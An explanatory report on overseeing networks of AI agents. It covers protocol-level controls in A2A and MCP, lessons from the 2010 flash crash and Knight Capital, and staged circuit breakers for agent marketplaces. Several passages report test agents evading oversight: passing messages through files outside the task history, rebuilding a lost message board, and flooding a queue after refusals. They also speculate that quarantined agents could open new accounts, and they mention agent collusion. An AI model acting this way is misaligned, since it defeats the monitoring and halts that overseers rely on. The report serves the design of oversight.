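A registry can reject an agent or remove it later. A2A has no standard registry, so each registry's operator decides which agents to admit and what justifies removing one. Because B's card is on B's own website, losing a listing makes B harder to find, but anyone who already has its address can keep sending it work.

Gateways offer stricter control over a company's own agents. The gateway in *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* can limit the cards they see to a list the company has approved. If the company also blocks traffic that avoids the gateway, its agents can't hire agents outside that list. Amazon's AgentCore platform combines a registry with access rules and audit logs, but Kang and Diponegoro found that it neither verifies what agents can do nor scores their conduct. The operator would have to learn of a dangerous group from another source, then decide whether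 to remove B, C or D even though none had broken a rule.

The issuer of a credential can revoke it by cancelling the token or refusing to renew it. MCP tokens are usually short-lived, so even a service that never checks for cancellations will stop accepting an old one fairly soon. But MCP ties an agent's registration to the authorisation server that issued it. If B uses 40 services with 40 separate issuers, cutting B off completely takes 40 decisions. *Model Context Protocol Grows Up* describes Enterprise Managed Authorization, which simplifies this for a company's own staff and agents by putting access to MCP servers under the company's internal identity system. It would not help the adviser cut off a stranger's agent from services the adviser doesn't control.

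Any agent or tool can also limit how many requests it accepts from one caller. A2A includes errors for when a service reaches its limit, and the reply can tell the caller when to try again, but the standard doesn't set the limits. A group with 100 accounts may get 100 times the allowance of a group with one. Neither protocol has a limit on requests across the whole network.

A can ask B to cancel the task. B must try, but may already have finished or reached a stage that it can't interrupt. The request covers one task at one agent. If B has hired other agents, B has to cancel their tasks itself, and A may not know that those agents exist. Cancelling also doesn't undo a payment or delete a file that B has already sent elsewhere. An outsider who notices something dangerous can't cancel the task without access to it.

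When an agent pays for a service, a payment company that belongs to neither side can refuse the transaction. A2A leaves payment authorisation to the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a payment layer from Google Cloud and PayPal. In Google's original design, the user signs a mandate, a digital statement of what the agent may buy and on what conditions, such as a maximum price. The seller and payment companies can check a purchase against the mandate and refuse it if it doesn't fit. This protects the user's money well, but it doesn't limit what many agents spend in total. For example, 1,000 agents with mandates for £50 each can together spend £50,000 without exceeding any mandate. An agent also needs no mandate to use a free service.

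### Scoring five protocols

Kang and Diponegoro checked whether five protocols, as they stood in June 2026, supported six functions that a self-governing group of agents would need. Besides MCP and A2A, they included IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), which routes messages between agents without a central registry, and ERC-8004, a draft standard for recording agents' identities and reputations on the Ethereum blockchain. They gave each protocol two points for every function it fully supported and one for partial support, for a maximum of 12.

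| Protocol | Membership | Deliberation | Voting | Recording dissent | Escalation to humans | Audit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A2A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ACP | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| ANP | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The low totals don't measure whether anyone could detect a new capability. The paper's main example is five agents deciding together whether a system meets a company's compliance rules, which requires them to argue, vote and record the minority's view. A protocol could fully support all of that and still give nobody a way to notice that the agents had become able to break into a bank. Membership, audit and escalation to humans matter most for detecting and stopping new capabilities, and on those three the best protocol, ERC-8004, scores two out of six.

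Some individual scores are also open to dispute. Kang and Diponegoro gave A2A no points for escalation to humans, which they define as having both a mechanism and conditions for using it. A2A lets an agent pause a task for human approval, so it has the mechanism and seems to deserve one point under their scoring rules. They gave MCP its point for audit partly because its sessions kept a record of the connection, but the July revision has since removed sessions. ACP had already merged into A2A in August 2025, so it was hardly a separate option by the time of the analysis.

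Kang works for DoiT International, a cloud services firm, and such firms may benefit if companies decide they need more governance software. But readers can check the scores against public specifications, and correcting the doubtful ones would still leave every total far below 12.

### When every message is allowed

Even a full set of controls could fail to stop the client who wants to write fake invoices. A has valid credentials, because the adviser is a genuine customer of the other three firms. Its permissions include gathering news, extracting figures and analysing them. The mandate covers the fees, every request carries a trace identifier, and all three tasks end as completed. B, C and D have no reason to refuse, because each checks only whether A may make one request, while the harm comes from what the client does with the three answers together.

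The trace identifier helps most here because it would let somebody connect the three tasks, but that person would still need to see the tasks' contents and recognise their purpose. A2A makes this harder because one of its guiding principles is "opaque execution", which means that agents can work together without revealing their plans, reasoning or tools. In *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) accept that this preserves each owner's independence, but say it makes errors harder to find, results harder to verify and liability harder to assign. They also say that real use will need fuller audit trails than A2A guarantees.

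A2A's privacy rules have a similar effect, because an agent must not reveal that a task exists to anyone without permission to see it. This stops a competitor from learning who B's customers are, and it also prevents an independent monitor from seeing the task unless one of the parties gives it access.

Under A2A, B may send the same live updates to several authorised subscribers, and A can register web addresses where B should report progress. The adviser could therefore have updates on all three tasks sent to an independent monitor without any change to the standard. The monitor would learn what A had asked for and received, but it would learn whom B had hired only if B's owner made a similar arrangement.

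Agents can also avoid the protocols. In July, OpenAI's test agents exchanged messages by leaving files in a package store, and no A2A task history would have included those messages.

### The case for leaving governance out

Keeping such a standard minimal has good reasons behind it. If A2A required a verified legal owner, an organization would have to decide what proof was sufficient, and it could exclude individuals, small firms or companies from particular countries. Companies might also refuse to adopt a standard that let a rival inspect their traffic or stop their agents. A bank and a games company need different rules, and each can add its own.

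Extra requirements also make more work for builders. Predoaia, Vu and colleagues built the same small team of agents with each protocol for *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (2026). A2A had better built-in support for long exchanges and tracking tasks, but was substantially more complex to implement. The comparison covers only one software task, but it suggests that builders who have a choice may avoid the protocol with more obligations. MCP's maintainers have been reducing the work its users must do, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) promotes the end of sessions as a way to make servers simpler to build and run.

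Kang and Diponegoro reply that when a standard leaves governance out, every application has to build its own. Any protocol can carry a vote or an audit entry as ordinary text, but other companies' software won't know how to read or enforce it. In June they had found no extensions to A2A that dealt with governance, though they expected extensions to narrow the gap within six to twelve months. They also cite an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a published map of permitted conduct and penalties reduced collusion between AI agents from 50% to 5.6%. The experiment shows that added rules can work, but not that they have to be in the protocol.

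Openness is a stronger argument against a compulsory gatekeeper than against a common format for records. A2A already requires callers to send the version number with each request, and adding a trace identifier would be a similarly small burden. The protocol could require one without specifying who may read the logs. A dishonest agent could send a new random number each time, but honest owners would still be able to match their records.

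A marketplace could get much of this without a new standard. An A2A agent can mark an extension as required and must then return an error to callers that don't support it. If a large registry listed only agents that required the tracing extension, callers would have to support tracing to use them. Agents outside the registry could still operate without it.

### Who maintains the standards

Google handed A2A to the Linux Foundation within three months of launching it. The Linux Foundation (2025) announced the project's launch there on 23 June 2025, though Kang and Diponegoro date the move to 2026. A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026.

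A protocol's maintainers decide what the next version requires and how long old features stay in the standard. In MCP, a feature marked for removal normally has to remain for at least twelve months. The A2A project also provides software that checks whether an agent follows the specification. But the maintainers take no part in the exchanges, so they can't disconnect an agent that fails the checks.

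New versions also spread slowly. A2A's JavaScript software development kit reached version 1.0 four months after the specification did. Agents can support both old and new versions, and an agent that receives a request without a version number must treat it as the older version 0.3. Even if the maintainers made tracing mandatory, agents could keep using an earlier version for as long as others accepted it.

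Companies that host agents have more direct power. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which helped to found the A2A project at the Linux Foundation, could each require tracing or a verified owner for agents on their clouds, even if the A2A standard does not. But a customer who objected could move the agent to another host and keep using the same protocol.

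## What happened in the 2010 flash crash, and who was made responsible afterwards?

Financial markets have long had programs that belong to different owners and react to one another. In the flash crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast, although no news could explain either move. The crash lasted less than half an hour. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated it together. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010) dates their final findings to 30 September, nearly five months later.

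### From 2:32 to 3:00 p.m.

The crash began in the market for E-minis, which are futures contracts that track the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. One contract was worth about $55,000 that day. An investor who owns shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, because if prices fall, a profit on the futures will offset a loss on the shares.

MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints the summary of the regulators' report. By 2:30 p.m. Eastern time, worries about Greek government debt had pushed the Dow Jones Industrial Average, another share index, down about 2.5%. Buy orders for E-minis in the order book, the exchange's list of orders waiting for a match, had also shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. When few orders are waiting, which traders call low liquidity, even a moderate sale can move the price.

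At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. The report did not name the company, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program meant to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

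The first buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly and never hold much for long, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences by buying something in one market and selling its equivalent in another. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold either shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, and so spread the selling pressure to the share market.

The high-frequency traders had built up about 3,300 contracts. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000, while the mutual fund's program was still selling, and the E-mini fell about 3%. Then they began passing contracts among themselves, which the report likens to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all volume, but their combined holdings rose by only about 200. Waiting buy orders fell to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level,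 and the price dropped another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where the E-mini trades, automatically paused trading for five seconds. According to Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*, this happens when a chain of automatic orders would otherwise move the price more than six index points up or down. During the pause, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through. The exchange then restarts trading with an auction, as it does each morning. After the restart, the E-mini's price steadied and soon began to rise, and SPY followed.

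Many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had built pauses into their own programs, and the sudden drop triggered many of them at about the same time. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges might later cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they had not heard about. Some firms returned but offered worse prices, and a significant number withdrew completely. Unlike the exchange's pause, which had stopped buyers and sellers together, the firms' separate pauses removed buyers while other people's sell orders kept arriving.

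Some of those orders were filled at stub quotes, which are prices far from a share's real value that dealers posted only because they had to offer to buy and sell at all times. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) gives the example of the consulting company Accenture, whose shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49, and at $39.51 by 2:50. Most prices were back to normal by 3:00. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades, in more than 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level. Such trades were rare, as over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of that level.

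### How trading volume sped up the sale

A program that sells a fixed share of volume assumes that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. Suppose other people's trades come to 10,000 contracts a minute, and a seller always sells 9% of the previous minute's total. Fast traders may then pass each contract on several times before a long-term buyer takes it, and every pass adds to the volume. If each contract changes hands *m* times, including the original sale:

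*volume this minute = 10,000 + m × 0.09 × volume last minute*

The table shows how many contracts the program sells each minute, starting from a volume of 10,000.

| Times each contract changes hands | Minute 1 | Minute 2 | Minute 3 | Minute 4 | Minute 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 981 | 988 | 989 | 989 |
| 6 | 900 | 1,386 | 1,648 | 1,790 | 1,867 |
| 12 | 900 | 1,872 | 2,922 | 4,056 | 5,280 |

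In the middle row, sales level off at about 1,957 a minute, twice the rate in the top row. In the bottom row they keep growing, because each contract sold leads the program to sell 1.08 more in the next minute. Sales grow this way whenever *m* is above 1 ÷ 0.09, or about 11. All three rows have the same number of long-term buyers.

The real loop was probably weaker. Themis Trading, a brokerage critical of high-frequency trading, calculated from the report's figures that about 424,000 contracts changed hands between 2:41 and 2:44. To meet its nine per cent target, the program would have had to sell about 38,000 contracts in those three minutes. It sold only about 35,000 in the whole 13 minutes up to 2:45, so it seems to have fallen behind when trading was busiest.

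### The dispute over causes

The regulators concluded that a large automated sale can trigger extreme price movements in a market already under stress, especially if the selling program ignores price. Critics replied almost at once. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, pointed out that the sale made up 1.3% of E-mini volume that day and less than 9% while it was under way. It also said its markets had worked properly. Themis Trading blamed the hot-potato trading instead of the sale, and Varma (2010), in *Flash crash report is superficial and disappointing*, found impressive graphs in the report but few convincing explanations.

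Eric Hunsader, who ran the market data firm Nanex, told Euromoney's *Securities trading* that the mutual fund's program was a red herring. Flood also questioned whether the program ignored price in *Flash Crash Report Points Finger at Wrong Source of Big Trade That Went Bad*. Nanex argued that the fund never placed orders priced to trade immediately. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen, who had data from Waddell & Reed itself and found that half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which trade at once at the best available price.

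The report's own figures partly support the critics. The program sold its last 40,000 or so contracts between the pause and about 2:51, at more than twice its earlier pace, while prices were rising. So the sale can't explain the crash unless buyers were also scarce.

Kirilenko and colleagues studied who was willing to buy, using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May across more than 15,000 accounts. They classed the 16 most active short-term traders as high-frequency traders. Together, these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. Their pattern of buying and selling did not change significantly as prices fell. An earlier draft, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made it worse. The evidence that they had limited capacity to buy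 is persuasive, but the data leave out orders that never led to a trade, which matter for the next possible cause.

In April 2015, the CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing. Spoofing means placing orders that you intend to cancel, to mislead other traders about supply or demand. Sarao's program kept four to six very large sell orders in the order book, at least three price steps above the best offer, and moved them as the price moved. The orders were close enough for other traders to see but unlikely to result in a sale.

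The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that on 6 May these orders were worth $170–200 million and made up 20–29% of all E-mini sell orders. The program changed them more than 81,000 times and cancelled them at 2:40, a minute before the steepest fall began. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and fraud, admitted contributing to the imbalance in the order book, and agreed to pay over $38 million. A judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

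Sarao's admissions do not establish that the crash depended on him. Aldrich and colleagues analysed the order book to the millisecond and found almost no relationship between orders as far from the market price as his and later price changes. They consider it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, and find the regulators' account consistent with the data. They can't rule out that some trading programs reacted to his orders. But the CFTC said he had used the program on more than 400 trading days, and only one of those days is known for a flash crash.

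Another possible cause is that arbitrage between markets broke down, which left the seller dependent on buyers in one market. Menkveld and Yueshen present suggestive evidence for this in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*. According to INSEAD Knowledge, they found that prices on different exchanges had drifted apart just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices drifted apart first were also the first to crash.

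The most convincing explanation combines a nervous market, a very fast sale, and intermediaries willing to hold only a small fraction of what was sold. It is less certain that the five-second pause caused the recovery. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some SPY trades arrived increasingly late as the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system started labelling these trades as late, and prices recovered immediately afterwards. The labelling began shortly after the pause, so traders may have returned because they could trust the data again. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary, and the regulators did not think data delays were the main cause of the crash.

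### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The flash crash involved many firms, and arguably every program did what its owner designed it to do. On 1 August 2012, a mistake at a single firm disrupted the market. Knight Capital was a broker, a firm that places orders for customers, and it handled about a tenth of US share trading. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new software to only seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the signal that switched the old code on.

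The old code split a customer's order into smaller ones and was supposed to stop once that order was complete. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop and had not retested the code. So when customers sent 212 small orders, the server kept sending new ones. In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks and acquired unwanted positions worth billions of dollars. It lost more than $460 million. Prices moved by over 10% in 37 stocks where Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

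Knight's staff had several chances to prevent or limit the damage. Before the market opened, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the old code, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. Technicians then removed the new software from the seven working servers, which activated the old code there too. Knight had no clear rules on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

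An exchange would have struggled to spot this error from individual orders, since each was valid and came from a genuine member. Only Knight could have compared the millions of orders it was sending with the 212 its customers had placed. The SEC found that Knight lacked this simple check. Knight had also missed a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by using test data in live trading. It fixed that fault but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

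### Duties after the crash

The SEC could punish Knight because the agency had adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. Over the following decade, US and European authorities gave duties to each kind of party.

| Party | Duty | Main rule | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers | Check orders before they reach the market | US Market Access Rule | In force; brokers had to comply from July 2011 |
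| Trading firms | Test and monitor programs, and be able to cancel all orders at once | EU rules under the MiFID II directive | In force since January 2018 |
| Exchanges | Keep each share's price within a moving band | US limit up–limit down plan | Began in 2013; permanent since 2019 |
| Exchanges | Halt the whole market after a large fall | US market-wide circuit breakers | Revised in 2013; permanent since 2022 |
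| Exchanges | Keep their own systems reliable | US Regulation SCI | In force since 2015 |
| Regulators | Use a single record of orders to reconstruct events | US Consolidated Audit Trail | Running since 2020, but cut back in 2025 |

Under the Market Access Rule, a broker must block orders, whether its own or from customers who trade through it, that would exceed preset credit or capital limits or that look mistaken or duplicated. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. Knight certified only that it had "processes" to comply, which the SEC counted as a violation in itself. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement of the rule.

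European rules are stricter for firms that write or run trading programs. A firm must test a program before using it, monitor it in real time, and review its systems every year. It must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel any or all of its outstanding orders on every exchange. In the United States, the CFTC proposed in 2015 to regulate automated futures traders directly, but withdrew the plan in 2020. It instead adopted broad principles for futures exchanges, so the exchanges set many of the rules for their members.

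Exchanges control the halts. In June 2010, the SEC approved a five-minute halt for any covered stock whose price moved 10% within five minutes, as CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported. A single bad trade could trigger this halt and still go through. The limit up–limit down plan replaced this halt with price bands that prevent such trades. For most large companies, the band is 5% above and below the average price of the last five minutes. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. With a band of this size, Accenture's shares could not have gone straight from about $40 to one cent. In late 2010, the SEC also ended stub quotes by requiring dealers to quote closer to the market price.

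The flash crash did not trigger the market-wide halts then in force, because they required a 10% fall in the Dow. The current halts are based on the S&P 500's fall from the previous day's close. Trading stops for 15 minutes after a 7% fall and again after a 13% fall, unless it is 3:25 p.m. or later. A 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% threshold would have stopped trading on 6 May 2010, when the main indices were already down over 4% before they fell another 5–6%.

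Regulation SCI requires exchanges to test their systems, plan for failures and report serious problems to the SEC. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but dropped the idea in 2025.

In 2012, the SEC ordered exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail so that investigators could follow each order from the customer through brokers and exchanges without collecting records from each of them. Brokers began reporting to it only in 2020. In 2025, the SEC stopped requiring the names and addresses of individual customers, and a federal appeals court threw out the system's funding arrangement. The audit trail covers shares and options but not futures, so it would not include E-mini orders, such as the mutual fund's sale or Sarao's spoofing. The CFTC has separate records from futures exchanges, and investigators would still have to combine both sets.

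### How well halts have worked

On 24 August 2015, US shares opened sharply lower after heavy losses in China. SEC staff counted 1,278 trading halts that day under the limit up–limit down plan, in 471 stocks and exchange-traded products. Many of the products were funds, whose prices normally stay close to the value of the shares they own. With some of those shares halted or not yet trading, arbitrageurs couldn't tell what the funds were worth, and some funds fell much further than their holdings. The halts prevented trades at absurd prices, but halting one security made it harder to price another. Exchanges later changed how they reopen a stock after a halt, to avoid repeated halts.

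China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and abandoned them within a week. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, and again on 7 January, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening. After the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell knew that a further fall of two percentage points would prevent them from selling until the next day, so they had a strong reason to sell as soon as trading resumed.

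Economists call this the magnet effect, because the threshold seems to pull the price towards it. Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994) described the incentive. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which a market-wide halt makes prices more volatile as they near the threshold, and makes them more likely to reach it. China's experience fits the model, but we can't tell from two days of panic how far prices would have fallen without the rule.

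The US market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020, on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, as investors reacted to the COVID-19 pandemic. Each time, trading stopped for 15 minutes after the S&P 500 fell 7%, and the index did not go on to reach the 13% fall that would have triggered a second halt. But the halts did not reverse the falls, and on 16 March the index ended the day down 12%. A working group of exchanges and other market participants concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended, and found no significant magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt. The exchanges were partly judging their own work, because they operate the halts. Sellers may also have had less reason to rush because the US thresholds were six percentage points apart, compared with two in China.

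Halts in single shares have mixed results too. Hautsch and Horvath found in *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (2019) that pauses on the Nasdaq exchange helped traders settle on a new price, but that prices were more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices was wider after trading resumed. Investors had real news to absorb during the pandemic halts but none in 2010, when a five-second pause may have been enough.

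## Would circuit breakers work on a network of agents?

Exchanges halt trading automatically when prices move too far, and several researchers and officials have suggested similar halts for AI agents, for different reasons. Two academics want to cut off feedback loops that run too fast for people. Central bankers fear that AI trading agents will all sell at once. Tomašev and colleagues want a way to slow or pause a whole market of agents, including when the market suddenly becomes more capable.

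### Too fast for people

*The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions* (Chiodo and Müller, 2025) describes programs that each follow a sensible rule but cause harm when they interact. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used pricing programs for the same biology book. One program set its price at 0.9963 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each daily round therefore multiplied the price by about 1.266, until the book cost more than $23 million. If the programs had changed their prices ten times a second, the price of a $20 book would have passed $2 million within five seconds and the annual output of the US economy within 12 seconds.

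Nobody could approve a response in that time. Chiodo and Müller suggest that governments may need to require automatic shutoffs for programs that interact with others, like those that drop control rods into a nuclear reactor. A shutoff would trip when a program suddenly worked much faster, on a larger scale or in a different pattern than usual. Shutting off one program can be enough. When one bookseller turned off its program, the price came down even though the other program kept running.

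The argument is strong for loops that grow quickly, but the paper also gives an example that a speed trigger would miss. AI models get worse when developers train them on other models' output, but the decline is gradual and hard to recognise, so there is no sudden change to trip a shutoff. Chiodo and Müller call their paper an early concept, and it reports no tests of a shutoff.

### Central banks and herding

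In June 2026, Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, mentioned market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for AI trading as something to explore, but did not propose a design. In *Agents of change*, a speech to a central banking forum, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Agents that react in the same way to the same event could make a market fall harder, so she asked whether the financial system can "observe and contain" agents' behaviour, as well as whether each firm can manage its own models. She also doubted that a person could realistically approve everything agents do.

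The Bank's governor went further in September, calling for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In November, Jonathan Hall of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading agents could collude and threaten liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The Bank has also considered stress testing AI's effect on finance (Claims Journal, 2026, *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector*).

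The danger still lies mostly in the future. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that only 2% of financial firms in an October survey had agents with broad autonomy, while 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled. The committee warned that agents could worsen a crisis even if each one worked as its owner intended.

Evidence on whether agents herd is thin. The Bank is studying the question with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which portfolio managers that run on language models compete with others that follow fixed rules. The researchers want to learn what makes the models' decisions move together, how stress amplifies this, and which interventions help. BIS plans to publish the simulation's design and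 observations, but the project is still under way and has reported no findings on herding.

In a preliminary draft, *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated classic laboratory experiments on investors with language models in place of people. The models herded less than the human participants had, which is reassuring. But agents can also sell together without copying anyone, because thousands of copies of one model may reach the same conclusion from the same news.

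In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Zheng (2026) trained three kinds of trading agent on cryptocurrency prices. Agents that followed the herd caused the most frequent but shortest episodes of stress, while manipulators caused the fewest but most persistent. Zheng concludes that regulators should set rules for particular kinds of behaviour rather than uniform limits on volatility or turnover. If the pattern holds beyond this small pilot, a circuit breaker that reacts to sudden price movements would often catch herd-following agents but miss manipulators.

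### No price, no venue and no membership list

A halt on trading agents could use the systems that exchanges already have. An exchange has a price to monitor, a venue that trades pass through, and a list of members who have agreed to its rules, while an open network of agents may have none of these.

| | Exchange | Open network of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Price, on a scale everyone accepts | No single number; candidates include message rates, computing use and new tools |
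| Who sees it | The exchange sees every order and trade on its own venue | Each owner sees its own agents' messages; an operator sees what it relays |
| Where a halt takes effect | The system that matches buyers and sellers | Gateways, registries, cloud hosts and payment services, none of which every agent uses |
| Who can order it | The exchange, under rules that a regulator approves | Each party for its own systems; nobody for the whole network |
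| State after a halt | Finished trades stand, and waiting orders can change | Tasks at many different stages, some with money spent or files sent |
| Time available | Seconds to minutes | Seconds for a runaway loop; weeks or months for a slow build-up |

Circuit breakers can work across multiple exchanges, as they do for US shares, but those exchanges are few and well known, and one regulator can require them all to stop together. Separate halts could cause trouble among agents, as trading firms' separate pauses did in 2010. If several data analysts like D stopped at once, their customers would overwhelm the analysts still working.

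AI companies already use a kind of circuit breaker. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, noted in a 2025 essay that companies monitor their agents and call in a person when activity crosses a threshold. These systems usually cover only one company's agents. SIPRI also noted that no framework requires or even enables AI companies to test how their agents behave with a competitor's.

### A halt in stages

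Tomašev and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by assuming a market with a boundary. In their design, agents trade in a controlled environment, each agent has an identity tied to a legal owner, and monitored gateways connect the market to the outside. A circuit breaker monitors the market for changes such as a rapid rise in transactions, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or a burst of new tools.

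The mildest response raises transaction fees or limits requests, either for very active agents or for one part of the market. An extra message normally costs an agent almost nothing, so it may send thousands. The fees resemble the taxes on financial transactions that economists have proposed to discourage very fast trading. Another part of the framework adds a middle step, in which the market quarantines agents that seem to have crossed a capability threshold and limits their resources. The strongest response pauses all non-essential activity and alerts analysts. Full operation resumes only after they have classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

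Suppose the four agents behind the financial report all use one marketplace, and its operator relays their messages. They usually exchange about 40 messages an hour. The operator might adopt these rules, which use invented numbers.

| Stage | Trigger | Operator's action | End of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | A group sends 200 messages in an hour, five times its usual number | Raises the fee from 1p to 10p a message and limits each agent to two messages a minute | An hour below 200 |
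| Quarantine | The group still sends 400 in an hour, or suddenly doubles its success rate on hard tasks | Blocks all messages to and from the group | A reviewer finds the cause, and the owners correct it |
| General pause | The operator quarantines 5% of all agents within an hour | Stops all non-essential activity | The operator contains the cause and restarts the market in steps |

On a day when many companies publish results, the adviser orders dozens of reports. D slows down, A resends its requests, and the group exceeds 200 messages. Limited to two messages a minute, A now pays at most £12 an hour in fees instead of £1.20. An investment adviser would hardly notice the increase, so the rate limit restrains A much more than the fees do.

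Limiting retries can be enough to end a jam. Suppose D can answer 100 requests a minute and normally receives 90 from its customers, but receives 150 in one busy minute. In the top row of the table, customers send two copies of every request that went unanswered in the previous minute. In the bottom row, the operator allows only one copy.

| Requests reaching D in minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
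|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of each unanswered request | 150 | 190 | 270 | 430 | 750 | 1,390 |
| One copy | 150 | 140 | 130 | 120 | 110 | 100 |

The jam grows without limit in the top row and clears in the bottom row without anyone stopping anything. This is the best case for a breaker, because the problem comes entirely from the agents' speed and a little friction removes it.

### When the quarantine arrives

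Suppose the rate limit fails and the operator quarantines the group. Agent A has B's news and C's figures, and is waiting for D. A2A has no task state for a halt ordered by an outsider, so A may not be able to tell the quarantine from a slow response by D unless the operator adds its own notice. A could wait, give up on the report or look for another analyst.

Agent B has paid an archive £5 for a document. The archive is outside the marketplace, so the document still arrives, but B can't pass it on and nobody refunds the £5. Agent C is halfway through extracting figures from some filings and can stop safely, because this work changes nothing outside C. Agent D is running code on a rented cloud computer. Blocking D's messages doesn't stop the computer, so D finishes an analysis that it can't deliver, and D's owner still pays the rent. If D has given part of the work to a fifth agent on another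 network, that agent keeps working too.

Tomašev and colleagues recognise this last problem. They want overseers to be able to track and interrupt every piece of work an agent has delegated, but only within the market.

Exchanges can halt between trades, so they rarely leave one half finished. Agents booking a holiday, one of Breeden's examples, could be halted after paying for the flight but before paying for the hotel. An operator could let every agent finish its current step, but this would delay the halt and let harmful steps finish too. It could also require agents to say in advance how they would undo each step, such as by cancelling a booking. But some steps are irreversible, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger.

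### Retries and detours

Agents may treat a halt as an obstacle to their task. In Anthropic's experiment with an overloaded job queue, agents responded to refusals by asking for a slot 30 times a second. OpenAI's test agents had a new message board within three days of losing the old one. A quarantined orchestrator with an urgent report to write might open a new account or hire an analyst through another registry.

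Chiodo and Müller point out that shutting off one member can be enough to stop a loop. That worked for the booksellers because their loop had only two members, but a group with a useful skill can often replace the member that stopped.

Chiodo and Müller also calculate that controls on some of the programs in a network affect a much larger share of the possible interactions. By the same arithmetic, a breaker that reaches 60% of agents interrupts 84% of possible pairs (1 − 0.4²), since halting either member stops the pair. But in a network of 1,000 agents, the 400 it doesn't reach could still form about a billion different groups of four. A breaker with partial reach could therefore ease a jam by removing most of the traffic, but a determined group could continue among the agents it missed.

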